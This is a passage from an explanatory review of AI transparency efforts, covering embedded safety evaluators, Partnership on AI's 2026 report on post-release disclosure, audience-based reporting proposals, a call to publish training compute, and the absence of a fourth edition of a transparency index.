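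However, the public has to trust what these evaluators report. Outsiders can download the index's reports and redo the scoring, but they can't repeat an investigation that relied on confidential access. Anthropic compared the METR staff to examiners who work inside banks. The comparison is generous, because banks can't choose their examiners, who have state authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them.

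Embedded evaluators mostly look at safety. They have little reason to publish a list of training datasets or what data workers are paid, so they can't replace public disclosure on those subjects.

### What remains public, and for whom

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that several large technology companies founded in 2016, is worried about this shift toward private disclosure. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly send information "behind closed doors", and that this can't create the trust that public disclosure can. The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 documents to see how 13 organizations report on what happens after they release their models.

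The leading organizations made significant progress in reporting how people use their models, and the public has more information than ever about this use and its possible effects on jobs. These results are more encouraging than the index's low scores for usage data in 2025.

But the public still can't tell how common serious harms are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of most other misuse is unknown. The group also found no published research from companies on the abuse of workers in their supply chains.

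Others think companies should first decide who needs the information. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers make different decisions and so need different facts. A benchmark result may help a customer choose a model but mean little to an investor. Allison-Hope and Wallace want companies to report on a regular schedule, in standard formats, with the same methods each year. Wallace works for Partnership on AI and Allison-Hope consults for it, and the article promotes the group's draft disclosure guidelines.

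Their argument shows a weakness in a single score out of 100, which adds up facts meant for very different readers. Critics of the first edition raised a similar objection. The third edition also falls short of the standard of consistency, since only nine indicators stayed the same. But if companies choose their own audience, they will probably favor investors and customers, who have money to offer. Data workers and people harmed by a model have much less influence over what companies publish, but an index can include questions on their behalf.

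*AI leaders say they want transparency*, which Bachler (2026) wrote with Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina for Our World in Data, proposes a simpler rule that would require companies to disclose one number, the computing power used to train each model. AI has improved partly through more computing power and partly through better methods. Progress from computing power could slow because chips and electricity are limited, while progress from better methods could continue quickly. Governments would want this number to help them judge which to expect.

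Outsiders can't work out training compute from the available estimates, which can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. Companies already have the figures and could publish them immediately. The proposal cites calls for openness by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026. Neither company disclosed its training compute in the 2025 index. The EU can already obtain this number privately, so the proposal amounts to a law requiring companies to publish what regulators can see.

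### No fourth edition yet

By early December 2026, Bommasani and colleagues had not published or announced a fourth edition of the index, and their website still showed the December 2025 results. Some citations give the index a 2026 date, but they refer to the journal version of the third edition or to Stanford's separate AI Index.

This doesn't necessarily mean the project has ended. The second and third editions were 19 months apart, and Wan and colleagues mention a 2026 edition, predicting that the EU's training-data summaries will raise scores. If scores on training data rise, the researchers will have to work out how much of the increase came from the ranking and how much from the threat of fines.
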